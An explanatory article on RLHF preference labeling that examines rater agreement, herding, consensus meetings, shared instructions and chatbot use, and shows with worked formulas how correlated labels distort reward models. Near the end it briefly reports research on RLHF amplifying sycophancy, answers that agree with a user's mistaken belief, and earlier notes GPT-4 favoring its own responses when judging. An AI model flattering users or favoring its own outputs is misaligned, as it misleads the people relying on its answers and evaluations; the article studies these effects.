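# Should human preference raters see each other's judgments before labeling?

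## What do preference raters do, and what could they see of each other's work?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of the models' answers. A developer shows people two answers to the same question, asks which is better, and uses many thousands of these choices to train the model to give the kind of answer people pick. The people who choose are preference raters (many papers call them annotators or labelers), and each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers use this method because nobody can write a formula for a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can tell which of two explanations is clearer.

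Projects often have several raters judge the same pair, and could show them each other's choices or reasons before they decide. This could help a rater catch a mistake they would otherwise miss, but the rater could also copy a colleague's mistake, adding a second wrong label that seems to confirm the first.

### How a choice becomes a score

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes the process in four steps. Raters rank a model's possible outputs. If several raters judged the same output, the developer combines their judgments, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the combined judgments, so that it can score any output, including those no person has read. Finally, the developer trains the language model further to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

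Companies publish little about how they collect preference labels. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, writes that as of 2026 no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. He names the HelpSteer datasets from the chipmaker NVIDIA as the largest recent public ones. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe the task in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The rater reads a prompt and two responses and scores each response separately for helpfulness, correctness and a few other qualities. The rater then chooses the better response, marks it as slightly better, better or much better, and writes down a reason. Raters cannot choose a tie, because the designers wanted them to look harder at small differences, but they can mark both responses as invalid. Three to five people do this independently for nearly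 every pair.

The raters range from gig workers to specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a larger successor dataset, drew on more than 6,400 people in 77 countries and regions. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience for code. Anthropic still buys this kind of work for its Claude models. ConductAtlas, a site that compares platforms' policy documents, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 on workers who help "through preference selection". dev.ua, relaying a Business Insider report, describes freelance software developers who run A/B tests for the coding tool Claude Code at $280 a task.

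A rater might have to choose between two answers to a medical question. Someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure tablet, has a bad headache and asks whether ibuprofen is safe. Answer A says in three sentences that an occasional dose is fine for most adults, and advises taking it with food and getting urgent help if the headache came on suddenly or with confusion. Answer B takes two paragraphs to recommend trying paracetamol (acetaminophen) first, because ibuprofen can make blood-pressure tablets work less well and, together with them, can strain the kidneys, but it doesn't explain when a headache is an emergency.

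To turn such picks into scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, calls the backbone of reward modeling. The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and the formula converts the difference between two numbers into the probability that a rater prefers A:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

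Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1/1.37, or 73%. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73%.

Training works in reverse, from choices to scores. For each label, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the rater's actual choice, and adjusts the reward model to reduce it. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the penalty is 0.31 when a rater picks A and 1.31 when a rater picks B. If three out of four raters pick A, the total penalty is smallest when the scores differ by the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, because the formula then gives A a probability of 75%. The split among raters therefore determines how far apart the two scores should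 be, and a developer who first reduces the four labels to one majority label loses that information.

Raters may also record how strongly they prefer the winner and why. When Wang and colleagues gave "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better", their reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, rose from 91.5 to 92.7. The written reasons did not help in the same way. A model trained to write a reason before naming the winner scored 88.1, compared with 90.0 for one trained only to name the winner. Another rater might still find the reasons useful.

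### How often raters agree

Preference raters agree more often than chance, though not by a wide margin. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation without knowing who or what had produced them. They agreed 71% of the time, and comparisons took them over an hour on average. Raters in *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) agreed only 56% of the time on which of two arguments was more persuasive. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had students relabel 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, with "no preference" as a third option. Two students gave the same verdict on 59% of pairs and picked opposite answers on about 19%.

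Rater agreement figures from 2022 still circulate, but they measure two different things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, reports that the labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group who had produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers, so that figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

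If every pair were equally hard, two raters who each independently picked the more popular answer 84% of the time would agree on 73% of pairs (0.84² + 0.16²). Real pairs vary in difficulty, and raters do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favored the same answer in 68% of them. When they had first rated one answer only slightly better, they favored it again in 17 of 29 cases. The sample was small, and the comparisons concerned a rather personal matter, how an assistant should use what it remembers about someone. Still, some of the apparent disagreement between two raters is probably inconsistency within each.

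Researchers often report Cohen's kappa instead of percentage agreement. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance: κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate and p_e the chance rate. If raters agree 75% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, used a version that gives large disagreements more weight and got 0.389 for the unfiltered HelpSteer2 ratings and 0.268 for MultiPref. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, and *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that two experts and two crowdworkers labeled each one. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters who compared replies for dementia care reached 0.52 on a related measure.

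Much higher published agreement figures tend to be calculated after filtering. In HelpSteer2-Preference, raters labeled each pair from −3 (response 1 much better) to 3 (response 2 much better), and the raw kappa was 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three closest labels for each pair, and dropped the pair if even those spanned more than two points. For example, a pair labeled −3, −1, 2 and 3 would be dropped, because its closest three labels, −1, 2 and 3, span four points. Kappa rose to 0.843, and to 0.878 once they also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero. The 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference also measures agreement only among the labels left after they removed outliers.

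Raters with medical expertise still disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed 29,511 cases in which two or more physicians judged whether a model's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians split on 22.5% of them. Few of these splits arose because some physicians were stricter than others, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in labels. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of a split by about 2.5, while questions on which medicine is unsettled drew no more disagreement than the rest. But missing context explained only about 3% of the variance, and most of the disagreement has no known source. The headache question also lacks context, since the person mentions neither age nor kidney trouble.

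### What one rater could see of another's judgment

Exposure means showing a rater some information about another rater's judgment of the same item. It can happen before the rater labels the item, after a private first label that the project keeps, or after the final label. The rater may see a vote count, a single label or a written reason, or may have a live conversation. The judgment may be a peer's, a senior reviewer's or the majority's. Under independent labeling, raters can see each other's judgments of an item only after submitting their final labels.

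Suppose a rater called Owen is about to label the headache item. On his own, he would pick the short answer A, because he has never heard that ibuprofen interacts with blood-pressure tablets. If the screen tells him that four of five earlier raters chose B, he may switch without learning anything about ibuprofen. He might also switch if the four were wrong. Researchers use the term herding when someone moves their answer toward other people's answers, for whatever reason. If Owen switches, the stored label is B, and nobody can find out later what he would have chosen by himself.

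A written reason gives Owen more information. Ruth, another rater, notes that only response B mentions the interaction. Owen can look up the interaction in a minute and then prefer B based on his own check. But the note also draws his attention to the interaction. Without the note, he might have noticed that only response A includes advice on when a headache is an emergency, which Ruth missed.

Owen could instead label first. The project stores his choice of A, shows him Ruth's label and reason, and lets him revise. If he changes his mind, the record contains both of his choices and the reason he read in between. If he doesn't, it shows that he still disagreed after reading her reason. Raters can also talk instead of exchanging notes. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), people rated the difficulty of test questions separately and then met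 to discuss the ones on which they were far apart. Settling a disagreement after the first labels are in, by discussion or by a further rater, is called adjudication. In a conversation, Owen can ask whether one tablet for one headache is enough to matter, and Ruth can concede that it may not be, but one of them can also prevail just by being more confident.

A senior reviewer's judgment carries more weight. Suppose a pharmacist who checks Owen's work has marked B as better. If Owen sees her mark before he labels, he may defer because she knows more or because she decides whether the project accepts his work, and the label will be the same either way. If she tells him only after his final label, and the project keeps that label, his judgment of this item stays independent. Her feedback instead affects the next twenty medical items, where he will look out for drug interactions and may also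 start to guess what she likes.

### What exposure can change

Most of these arrangements would probably make Owen and Ruth agree more often, but more agreement doesn't necessarily mean better data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early OpenAI paper, reports that researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons, about 80% of the easiest, and about 95% of those they had discussed. They may have corrected each other's slips, one of them may have persuaded the others, or some may have given up a reasonable preference. The 95% figure is consistent with all of these explanations, so accuracy, error correlation and real disagreement need to be measured separately.

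Accuracy is how often a rater's label matches what the project counts as right, which for preferences depends on the raters' role. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, in which case a label is right if the designers would have chosen the same. They may supply evidence about some fact, such as whether an answer is true. Or they may have authority, as a representative sample of the public, to decide how the system should behave. In that role, no outside standard applies to their labels, so low agreement is not a fault. Owen's ignorance of the drug interaction is a defect if his role is to supply evidence, while his taste for short answers is a mistake only if he is standing in for designers who like long ones.

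Error correlation is the degree to which raters are wrong on the same items in the same direction. It can rise without changing each rater's accuracy. Three raters who are each right 80% of the time, and who err independently, produce a correct majority on about 90% of items (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If two of them copy the third, each is still right 80% of the time, but the majority's accuracy falls to 80%. The developer has paid for three labels that contain only as much information as one, although their unanimity makes them look like stronger evidence.

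Real disagreement is disagreement that would remain if nobody had made a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that raters favored opposite answers on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, excluding pairs on which no rater had a strong preference. They read samples of these pairs and concluded that individual taste or an unclear request explained most of the disagreements. Owen, for example, might know a lot about ibuprofen and still want a three-sentence answer when he has a headache. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and outright errors played a part in 14% and 24%. Zhang and colleagues could study these disagreements only because the makers of both datasets had kept each rater's label, although the public versions had contained only the combined labels. If the raters had agreed on an answer through discussion before anyone recorded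 a choice, there would have been no individual labels to study.

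## How independent are preference labels in current projects?

Most preference datasets with documented methods come from raters who worked separately. When raters do see each other's judgments, they usually do so after labeling, when a reviewer checks a label or two raters meet to settle a disagreement. Developers publish much less about that stage. Raters who never see each other's labels still share instructions, employers and deadlines, and sometimes use the same chatbot. Any of these can lead several raters to make the same mistake.

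### Projects with several raters per pair

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA explicitly required the data-labeling company Scale AI to have raters label each HelpSteer2-Preference pair independently, and they kept this rule for HelpSteer3-Preference. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how the same project collected scores for individual answers. In the first HelpSteer dataset, one person had scored each answer. For HelpSteer2, three people scored each answer for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and if their scores were more than two points apart, two more people scored it. The project then kept only the three closest scores, as it did with preference labels.

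Suppose three people score the short headache answer 4, 4 and 1. Because their scores span three points, two more people score it. If they give it 4 and 1, the three closest scores are all 4, and the dataset shows complete agreement about an answer that two of the five raters thought poor. If they both give it 1, the three closest scores are all 1, and the dataset shows complete agreement that the answer is poor. In both cases the five raters worked independently, and keeping only the three closest scores removed their disagreement from the dataset.

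Agreement on helpfulness, measured by weighted kappa, rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after NVIDIA and Scale AI changed their procedures, and to 0.791 after NVIDIA dropped the roughly 10% of samples whose remaining scores were still too far apart. The procedural changes included clearer instructions for awkward cases, such as how to score an answer to an unclear request. They also included the rule about the three closest scores, and Scale AI removed the work of raters who consistently disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues report one figure for all these changes, so nobody can tell how much of the rise came from raters understanding the task better and how much came from removing scores that disagreed. Across all stages, about half of the annotations never reached the final dataset. Wang and colleagues accept that some of the differences came from taste rather than misunderstanding, which is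 partly why they tolerated a spread of two points.

MultiPref treats disagreement more lightly, using the majority choice of four raters per pair as the official label. Raters can call a tie, and about 26% of the individual labels that *ResponseRank* analyzed were ties. The raters came from Prolific, where people normally do paid research tasks alone, so they probably didn't see each other's choices. Zhang and colleagues count 189 raters and *ResponseRank* counts 227, or about 200 pairs per person either way. Zhang and colleagues estimate that about 1,000 raters judged 75 examples each in HelpSteer2. Even when raters judge a pair independently, each brings the same habits to many pairs, so a dataset contains fewer separate viewpoints than its number of labels suggests.

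### One label per pair and a shared chat room

Some projects pay for only one label per comparison. For InstructGPT, the 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most comparisons to save money. This prevents herding on those comparisons, but it also makes it impossible to tell whether Owen chose the short headache answer because he likes short answers or because he missed the drug interaction.

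The labels weren't independent of each other either. Contractors ranked four to nine answers to a prompt at once, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs, all from one person in one sitting. If that person likes bulleted lists, that preference can affect many of the 36 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues describe the comparisons within one ranking as very correlated.

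Ouyang and colleagues also kept the team to about 40 contractors so that they could communicate closely with them, and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Suppose Owen asks whether a missing drug warning matters more than a clear layout, and a researcher replies that it does. Owen hasn't seen another rater's label, but everyone who reads the reply may judge hundreds of later items the same way. A correct answer improves all their labels, but if the researcher has overlooked something, they all make the same mistake, and asking more people from the same chat room won't reveal it. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that by writing the instructions and answering these questions, they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences.

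All this contact doesn't seem to have made the contractors uniform. They agreed with each other slightly less often than a separate group of labelers who had not been screened the same way, although the two groups may have judged different items. Ouyang and colleagues also divided their contractors into five groups and trained reward models on the labels from four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of contractors in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of contractors in the held-out group 69.6% of the time. The small gap suggests that few habits were peculiar to one group, but this comparison can't detect habits that all five groups picked up from the same instructions and chat room.

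According to *HelpSteer* (2023), the vendor Scale AI gives its workers community discussion channels with trained moderators. These channels are for questions and support, and there is no sign that raters use them to compare labels on particular items. But a worker could learn there what reviewers tend to reject.

### Reviewers and consensus meetings

Labels often stop being independent during quality control. At least two people reviewed each HelpSteer2 annotation, in addition to automated checks. A reviewer normally starts from the existing label. If Owen has chosen the short headache answer and explained that it is clear and covers emergencies, the reviewer has to decide whether his choice is defensible, which it probably is. The reviewer can therefore approve his label even though they might have chosen the long answer if they had seen the two answers without it. Wang and colleagues give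 only a combined figure for everything that the vendor and NVIDIA removed, so the reviewers' effect on the data is unknown.

Some of Google's contract raters go further and discuss their differences. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints a September 2025 Guardian investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former workers at GlobalLogic, whose staff rate Google's AI search summaries and answers from its Gemini chatbot. One current worker, who wished to stay anonymous, said she usually sees a prompt and two answers, chooses the one that fits the guidelines better, and rates any violations. Other raters then get the same cases. If their ratings don't match, the raters hold a consensus meeting to resolve the difference. In practice, she said, the more domineering of the two "bullied the other into changing their answers".

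One person's account doesn't establish how often such meetings go wrong. Bansal reports that researchers think the method can improve accuracy, but also quotes Casilli, a sociologist at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, who warned that people with more cultural capital or more motivation may sway the group's decision and skew the results. Both could happen in the same meeting. Ruth might tell Owen about a drug interaction he needed to know about, and then talk him out of his reasonable view that the answer should mention emergencies.

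Both raters submit a rating before they meet, so GlobalLogic has two independent labels at that point. Bansal does not report whether GlobalLogic keeps these labels. Keeping them would let someone check later whether the agreed answers were better than the original ones, and whether the same raters kept winning disagreements.

Google responded that its suppliers employ the raters, and that ratings are one of many combined measures of how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". GlobalLogic declined to comment. If Google's description is right, a bad consensus meeting distorts a measurement of Gemini rather than the reward that trains it. Ratings could still indirectly affect what users get if a company used them to choose between two versions of a model.

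Outsiders know about these meetings because workers talked to a reporter. The size of Google's contract workforce isn't public either. Someone who works with the GlobalLogic raters estimated it at up to 12,000 people across seven to ten contractors (The Nation, 2025). Other developers have disclosed totals and little else. Wang and colleagues point out that Meta reported over a million comparisons for Llama 2 and 10 million examples of fine-tuning and preference data combined for Llama 3, without further detail. Lambert calls the collection of preference data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. For most models now in use, the public can't find out whether raters saw earlier labels, how often a review or meeting changed a label, or whether the developer kept the original, though developers could publish all three without releasing any prompts.

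### Preferences taken from public votes

Some preference datasets come from public votes instead of paid raters. Wang and colleagues mention two early ones, Stanford Human Preferences, built from Reddit, and Stack Exchange Preferences, built from a network of question-and-answer sites. Two replies to the same post take the place of two model answers, and the one with the higher score counts as preferred. These voters saw far more of each other's judgments than most paid raters do. Both sites normally show a running score beside each reply and put high-scoring replies near the top, where more people read them, although some Reddit communities hide scores for the first few hours.

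Stanford Human Preferences corrects for part of this. An earlier comment has more time to collect votes, so a higher score may only mean that more people saw it. The dataset therefore includes a pair only when the higher-scoring comment was posted later. For example, if a comment posted at nine o'clock gets 40 points and one posted at eleven gets 60, the pair is included. If the scores are reversed, it is left out. This deals with the advantage of being posted early, but not with the effect of chance early upvotes. If the eleven o'clock comment got three quick upvotes from people who happened to like it, everyone who came later saw a comment that was already doing well. Experiments with visible votes are needed to tell how much that matters.

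Stack Exchange Preferences converts upvotes into a score on a logarithmic scale and adds a point for the answer the asker accepted. The logarithm shrinks large leads, so an answer with 100 votes doesn't count as ten times better than one with 10. But apart from creating some ties through rounding, it doesn't change which of two answers ranks higher, and a preference label records that order. If early votes put the wrong answer ahead, it stays ahead after the conversion.

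### Shared instructions

Paid raters who work alone still read the same instructions. Bansal saw a document from April 2025 in which GlobalLogic told raters that a response is not a safety violation if it only repeats hate speech or other harmful material from the user's prompt. Google says its policies on hate speech have not changed. Raters who judged such a response separately might all have marked it as a violation before April and all have passed it in May. In both cases, their agreement would mostly reflect the instructions.

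Raters who stand in for the designers are supposed to follow the designers' rule. Other raters are meant to supply evidence or represent the public, and when three of their labels follow from one rule, those labels together contain about as much information as the rule itself.

Calibration has the same effect, because the developer or vendor corrects early work until raters apply the standard as intended. Lambert describes a typical contract as about six weeks of weekly deliveries. The first weeks are for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard a larger share of those batches. By the time the data are usable, the raters have therefore had several rounds of feedback from the same source.

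In HelpSteer3-Preference, vendor training may have influenced the raters' labels. Scale AI's raters labeled the general, science and code questions, and most often chose "better" for one response or the other. A second vendor, Translated, handled the multilingual questions, and its raters' labels clustered around zero, meaning they more often expressed little or no preference. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI might explicitly or implicitly train its raters to give stronger judgments. They also suggest that models may differ less on the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, a collection of older and perhaps easier conversations.

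Neither explanation alone fits all of their data. Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference, and those cluster around zero, so the vendor can't be the only cause. Nor can the source of the prompts, because the code prompts came from ShareGPT too and their labels don't cluster around zero. Scale AI may have changed its training between the two projects, or code answers may differ more in quality, since some programs work and others don't. Settling this would require giving the same pairs to both vendors. But if the vendor's training played a part, thousands of people who never saw each other's labels learned the same way of using the scale.

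### The reward for agreeing

Raters also have reasons to guess what others will choose. Ouyang and colleagues hired contractors partly based on how often they agreed with the researchers on a test task. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field, describes the practice of keeping only labelers who agree closely with experts. For HelpSteer2, Scale AI removed the work of people who often disagreed with other raters.

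These rules catch careless and dishonest workers, whose labels agree with nobody's, but they can also catch people with minority tastes. Suppose ten careful raters judge pairs in which both answers are correct and only the length differs. Seven prefer the longer answer and three prefer the shorter one. Each of the seven agrees with six of the nine other raters (67%), while each of the three agrees with only two (22%). If the vendor drops everyone who agrees with fewer than half of the others, it drops all three. The remaining seven agree on every pair, which makes it look as if everybody prefers longer answers. On a real project, most pairs would differ in more than length, so the gap between the two groups would be smaller, but the minority would still agree less with the other raters.

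The vendor may not need to drop anyone. If the three raters know about the rule and want to keep their jobs, they can start choosing the longer answer. They can do this without seeing any labels, as long as they have a good idea of what most raters like. Each is then predicting the majority's choice instead of reporting a preference, and the labels move toward the expected consensus as they would if the screen showed a vote count.

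There is fairly good evidence that agreement with other raters affects who gets to work, but weaker evidence that it affects pay. *HelpSteer* lists the project, the skills it needs and regional living costs as factors in Scale AI's pay rates. The list doesn't include agreement with other raters, but it isn't complete. Even without an effect on pay, the risk of losing access to the work is a strong incentive to agree, particularly for freelancers.

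The effect of an agreement rule also depends on whom the rater has to agree with. If the vendor scores Owen on test items that experts have checked, and the experts are right about the drug interaction, learning about it raises his score. But learning about it lowers his score if the vendor compares him only with other raters and most of them have never heard of the interaction.

### Shared working conditions

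Raters on one project often work under the same pressure. One GlobalLogic rater told Bansal that her time limit for reading, checking and rating about 500 words or more fell from 30 minutes to 15 per task. Workers on Gemini could also no longer skip prompts outside their expertise. They had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest. These shared conditions can lead three separate raters to pick the wrong answer for the same reason. If it takes 20 minutes to discover that a cited study doesn't support an answer, raters with 15 minutes will all tend to miss the problem. If they know nothing about the topic, they will probably rely on the same cues, such as whether the answer sounds confident.

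Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose a more specific mechanism. They suggest that people who work under sustained stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, may come to prefer answers that immediately comfort and validate the user. If many raters share these conditions, their labels would drift in the same direction. Raters could reach this state through distressing prompts in preference work itself, or by moving between preference work and content moderation for the same vendor.

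Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that a few stressed raters can matter even among many thousands of labels. In their example, raters produce 20% of labels under stress, and stress raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, so the overall chance rises by 0.20 × 0.15, or 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove this shift, because averaging cancels only random errors.

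Correlation between raters adds a separate problem, a loss of precision. For raters in equal groups of n people, with a correlation of ρ within each group, the loss is a factor of

D = 1 + (n − 1)ρ

With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, D is 1 + 199 × 0.1, or 20.9. A workforce of 1,000 people then has an effective number of raters of about 48 (1,000/20.9), meaning that 48 fully independent people would give an equally precise average. Correlation from shared instructions or a shared supervisor would raise D in the same way as correlation from stress.

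Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk chose all of these figures to illustrate the argument rather than measuring them, and they point out that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. Most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it doesn't show that strain changes which of two answers people prefer. Bansal's article describes one job that involved both kinds of work. Rachael Sawyer joined GlobalLogic as a writing analyst, began by rating summaries and occasionally handling violent or sexual material, and ended up handling such material full-time. Her experience makes the second route plausible, but it isn't evidence about her preferences between answers.

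Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk predict that raters will increasingly prefer validating answers as they read more distressing material. Developers could test this with rater identities and work histories, which they may already have but don't publish. If labels stayed stable over time after the analyst controlled for changes in topic, model and instructions, the hypothesis would be much weaker. The order of assignments would matter too, since a vendor might send distressing items to its most experienced raters, whose preferences could differ for other reasons.

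### Asking the same chatbot

The most direct way for separate raters to reach the same judgment is to take it from the same source. If Owen, Ruth and a third rater each paste the headache question and both answers into the same chatbot and copy its verdict, all three labels reflect the chatbot's opinion. NVIDIA banned AI tools for HelpSteer3-Preference but encouraged raters to search the web to check facts. When that project began in August 2024, Google was already placing AI-written summaries above some search results. A rater who searched the web and avoided AI tools could still have read a language model's view of whether ibuprofen is safe with lisinopril.

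The chatbot's errors may also be biased toward particular answers. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4, an OpenAI model that several earlier projects used in place of human raters, tended to favor its own responses and those of models trained to respond like it. If raters consult such a model, that bias could enter data that a developer bought specifically for its human judgments.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how far people follow a model's suggestions. Their 410 crowdworkers marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations, rather than comparing model answers. The study used 200 excerpts from New York conversations about vaccines and health and 200 from Boston conversations about life in the city, and five people labeled each excerpt. A control group saw no suggestions. Other groups saw themes that a language model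 had picked, presented as a list of suggested tags, as a list identified as AI-generated, or as labels already highlighted on the screen.

The suggestions had a large effect. On the New York excerpts, the share of GPT-4's labels that at least three of the five people matched rose from 40% without suggestions to between 81% and 87% with them, depending on how the suggestions appeared. The share that all five matched rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the labels were already highlighted. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a somewhat smaller effect, with a majority matching 65% of them.

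A vendor that checked for rushed work would not have caught the copied labels, and its agreement statistics would have improved. People who saw suggestions averaged between 66 and 91 seconds per New York excerpt, compared with 54 in the control group, though part of the difference may come from an extra question about how useful the suggestions were. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group and felt more confident.

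The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the New Yorkers. In the control group, a majority applied the theme "basing decisions on data" to 4 excerpts. Among people who saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list, a majority applied it to 19. Someone using the second set of labels would conclude that data played a much bigger part in these New Yorkers' decisions about vaccines.

The labels also made the models look better. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4's labels against the majority labels using F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes. The same GPT-4 labels averaged 0.47 against the control group's labels and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. Llama's average rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

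Some of the changed labels may have been improvements. The themes were open to interpretation, and Schroeder and colleagues had no answer key to distinguish people who noticed something new from those who simply deferred. The experiment also gave people suggestions they hadn't asked for, while a preference rater who opens a chatbot has chosen to ask and may be more or less inclined to believe it. Experts might resist suggestions better than crowdworkers. But participants never saw each other's labels, and their answers still converged because they had all seen the same suggestions.

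## What do correlated labels do to a reward model?

A developer who collects five labels for a pair of answers usually wants to know how raters in general would split between them. The average of five votes is a rough estimate that improves with more raters, but it improves much more slowly if the raters have copied each other or tend to miss the same things.

### How many raters a group is worth

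Count each vote for the short headache answer as 1 and each vote for the long one as 0, and write σ² for the variance of a single vote. The average of n independent votes has a variance of σ²/n. If any two votes have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their sum contains n(n − 1) extra terms of size ρσ². Dividing the total by n² gives

Variance of the average = (σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The second factor is the loss D that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculated for a whole workforce, applied here to the raters of one pair. Dividing n by this factor gives the effective number of raters:

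Effective number of raters = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five raters with a correlation of 0.3 are worth 5/2.2, or about 2.3 independent raters.

| Raters | Worth at ρ = 0 | Worth at ρ = 0.1 | Worth at ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

At a correlation of 0.3, even a very large group of raters provides no more information than about 3.3 (1/0.3) independent raters. Five raters with a correlation of 0.1 provide more information than a hundred with a correlation of 0.3, so a developer might do better to reduce the correlation than to hire more raters.

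Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters, but *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured it among nine language models acting as judges. The main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two answers, the nine votes were worth 2.0. When all nine models agreed on the main task, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent judges of the same quality.

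People did better. Kohli estimates that ten human labels on questions like these provide as much information as 4.0 to 5.8 independent labels, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16 between labels. The correlation probably arises because some questions mislead nearly everybody.

### How herding stretches the score gap

In the Bradley–Terry model, the score gap that best fits a split among raters is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share who prefer the winning answer. If 70% of raters would prefer the short headache answer on their own, the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. Suppose the first few raters happen to pick it, later raters see their votes, and the split ends up at 90–10. The gap is then ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, which is 2.6 times as large even though the raters have learned nothing new about ibuprofen.

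The usual test of a reward model would not reveal this, because it measures how often the model gives the preferred answer a higher score, and the short answer scores higher in both cases. Comparing the model's predicted probabilities with held-out labels would not help either if the raters who gave those labels had also seen earlier votes, because the labels would split 90–10 too. The developer would need some labels from raters who had not seen any votes.

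The size of the gap affects how often a language model trained on the scores gives each answer. Training normally rewards high scores but subtracts a penalty for moving away from the original model. If λ is the strength of that penalty, then in the ideal solution that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use, training multiplies the odds of producing the higher-scoring answer rather than the other by exp(gap/λ). If both headache answers start out equally likely and λ = 1, the trained model gives the short answer 70% of the time under the true gap and 90% under the stretched one. With λ = 0.5, the figures are 84% and 99%, so under the stretched gap the model gives the longer answer only 1% of the time, although 30% of raters preferred it.

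Strengthening the penalty can partly remedy this. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. If herding stretched every gap 2.6 times, the developer could cancel the effect by making the penalty 2.6 times stronger. A uniform stretch would also make no difference to a developer who generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, since only the order of the scores matters.

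But herding would probably widen some gaps much more than others, depending on which items showed a vote count and how the early votes fell. Suppose there are four questions, each with a long and a short answer that the model is equally likely to give before training. Raters prefer the long answer 65–35 on three of them and the short answer 70–30 on the fourth. If gaps favoring the long answer count as positive, the average gap is (3 × 0.62 − 0.85)/4, or about +0.25, so light training on these scores makes answers longer overall. If herding turns the fourth split into 90–10, the average falls to about −0.09 and training makes answers shorter, even though raters still prefer the long answer on three of the four questions.

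*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result for answers that agree with a user's mistaken belief. When the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, the average of these log-odds determines which kind of answer gets the higher average score, so a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many mild ones.

### Random mistakes and shared leanings

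Random mistakes have the opposite effect on the gap. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a careless rater as someone who flips a coin. If a fifth of the labels are coin flips, a 70–30 split looks like 66–34 and the gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.66. The right answer still ranks higher, and a pair on which raters are evenly divided still looks evenly divided.

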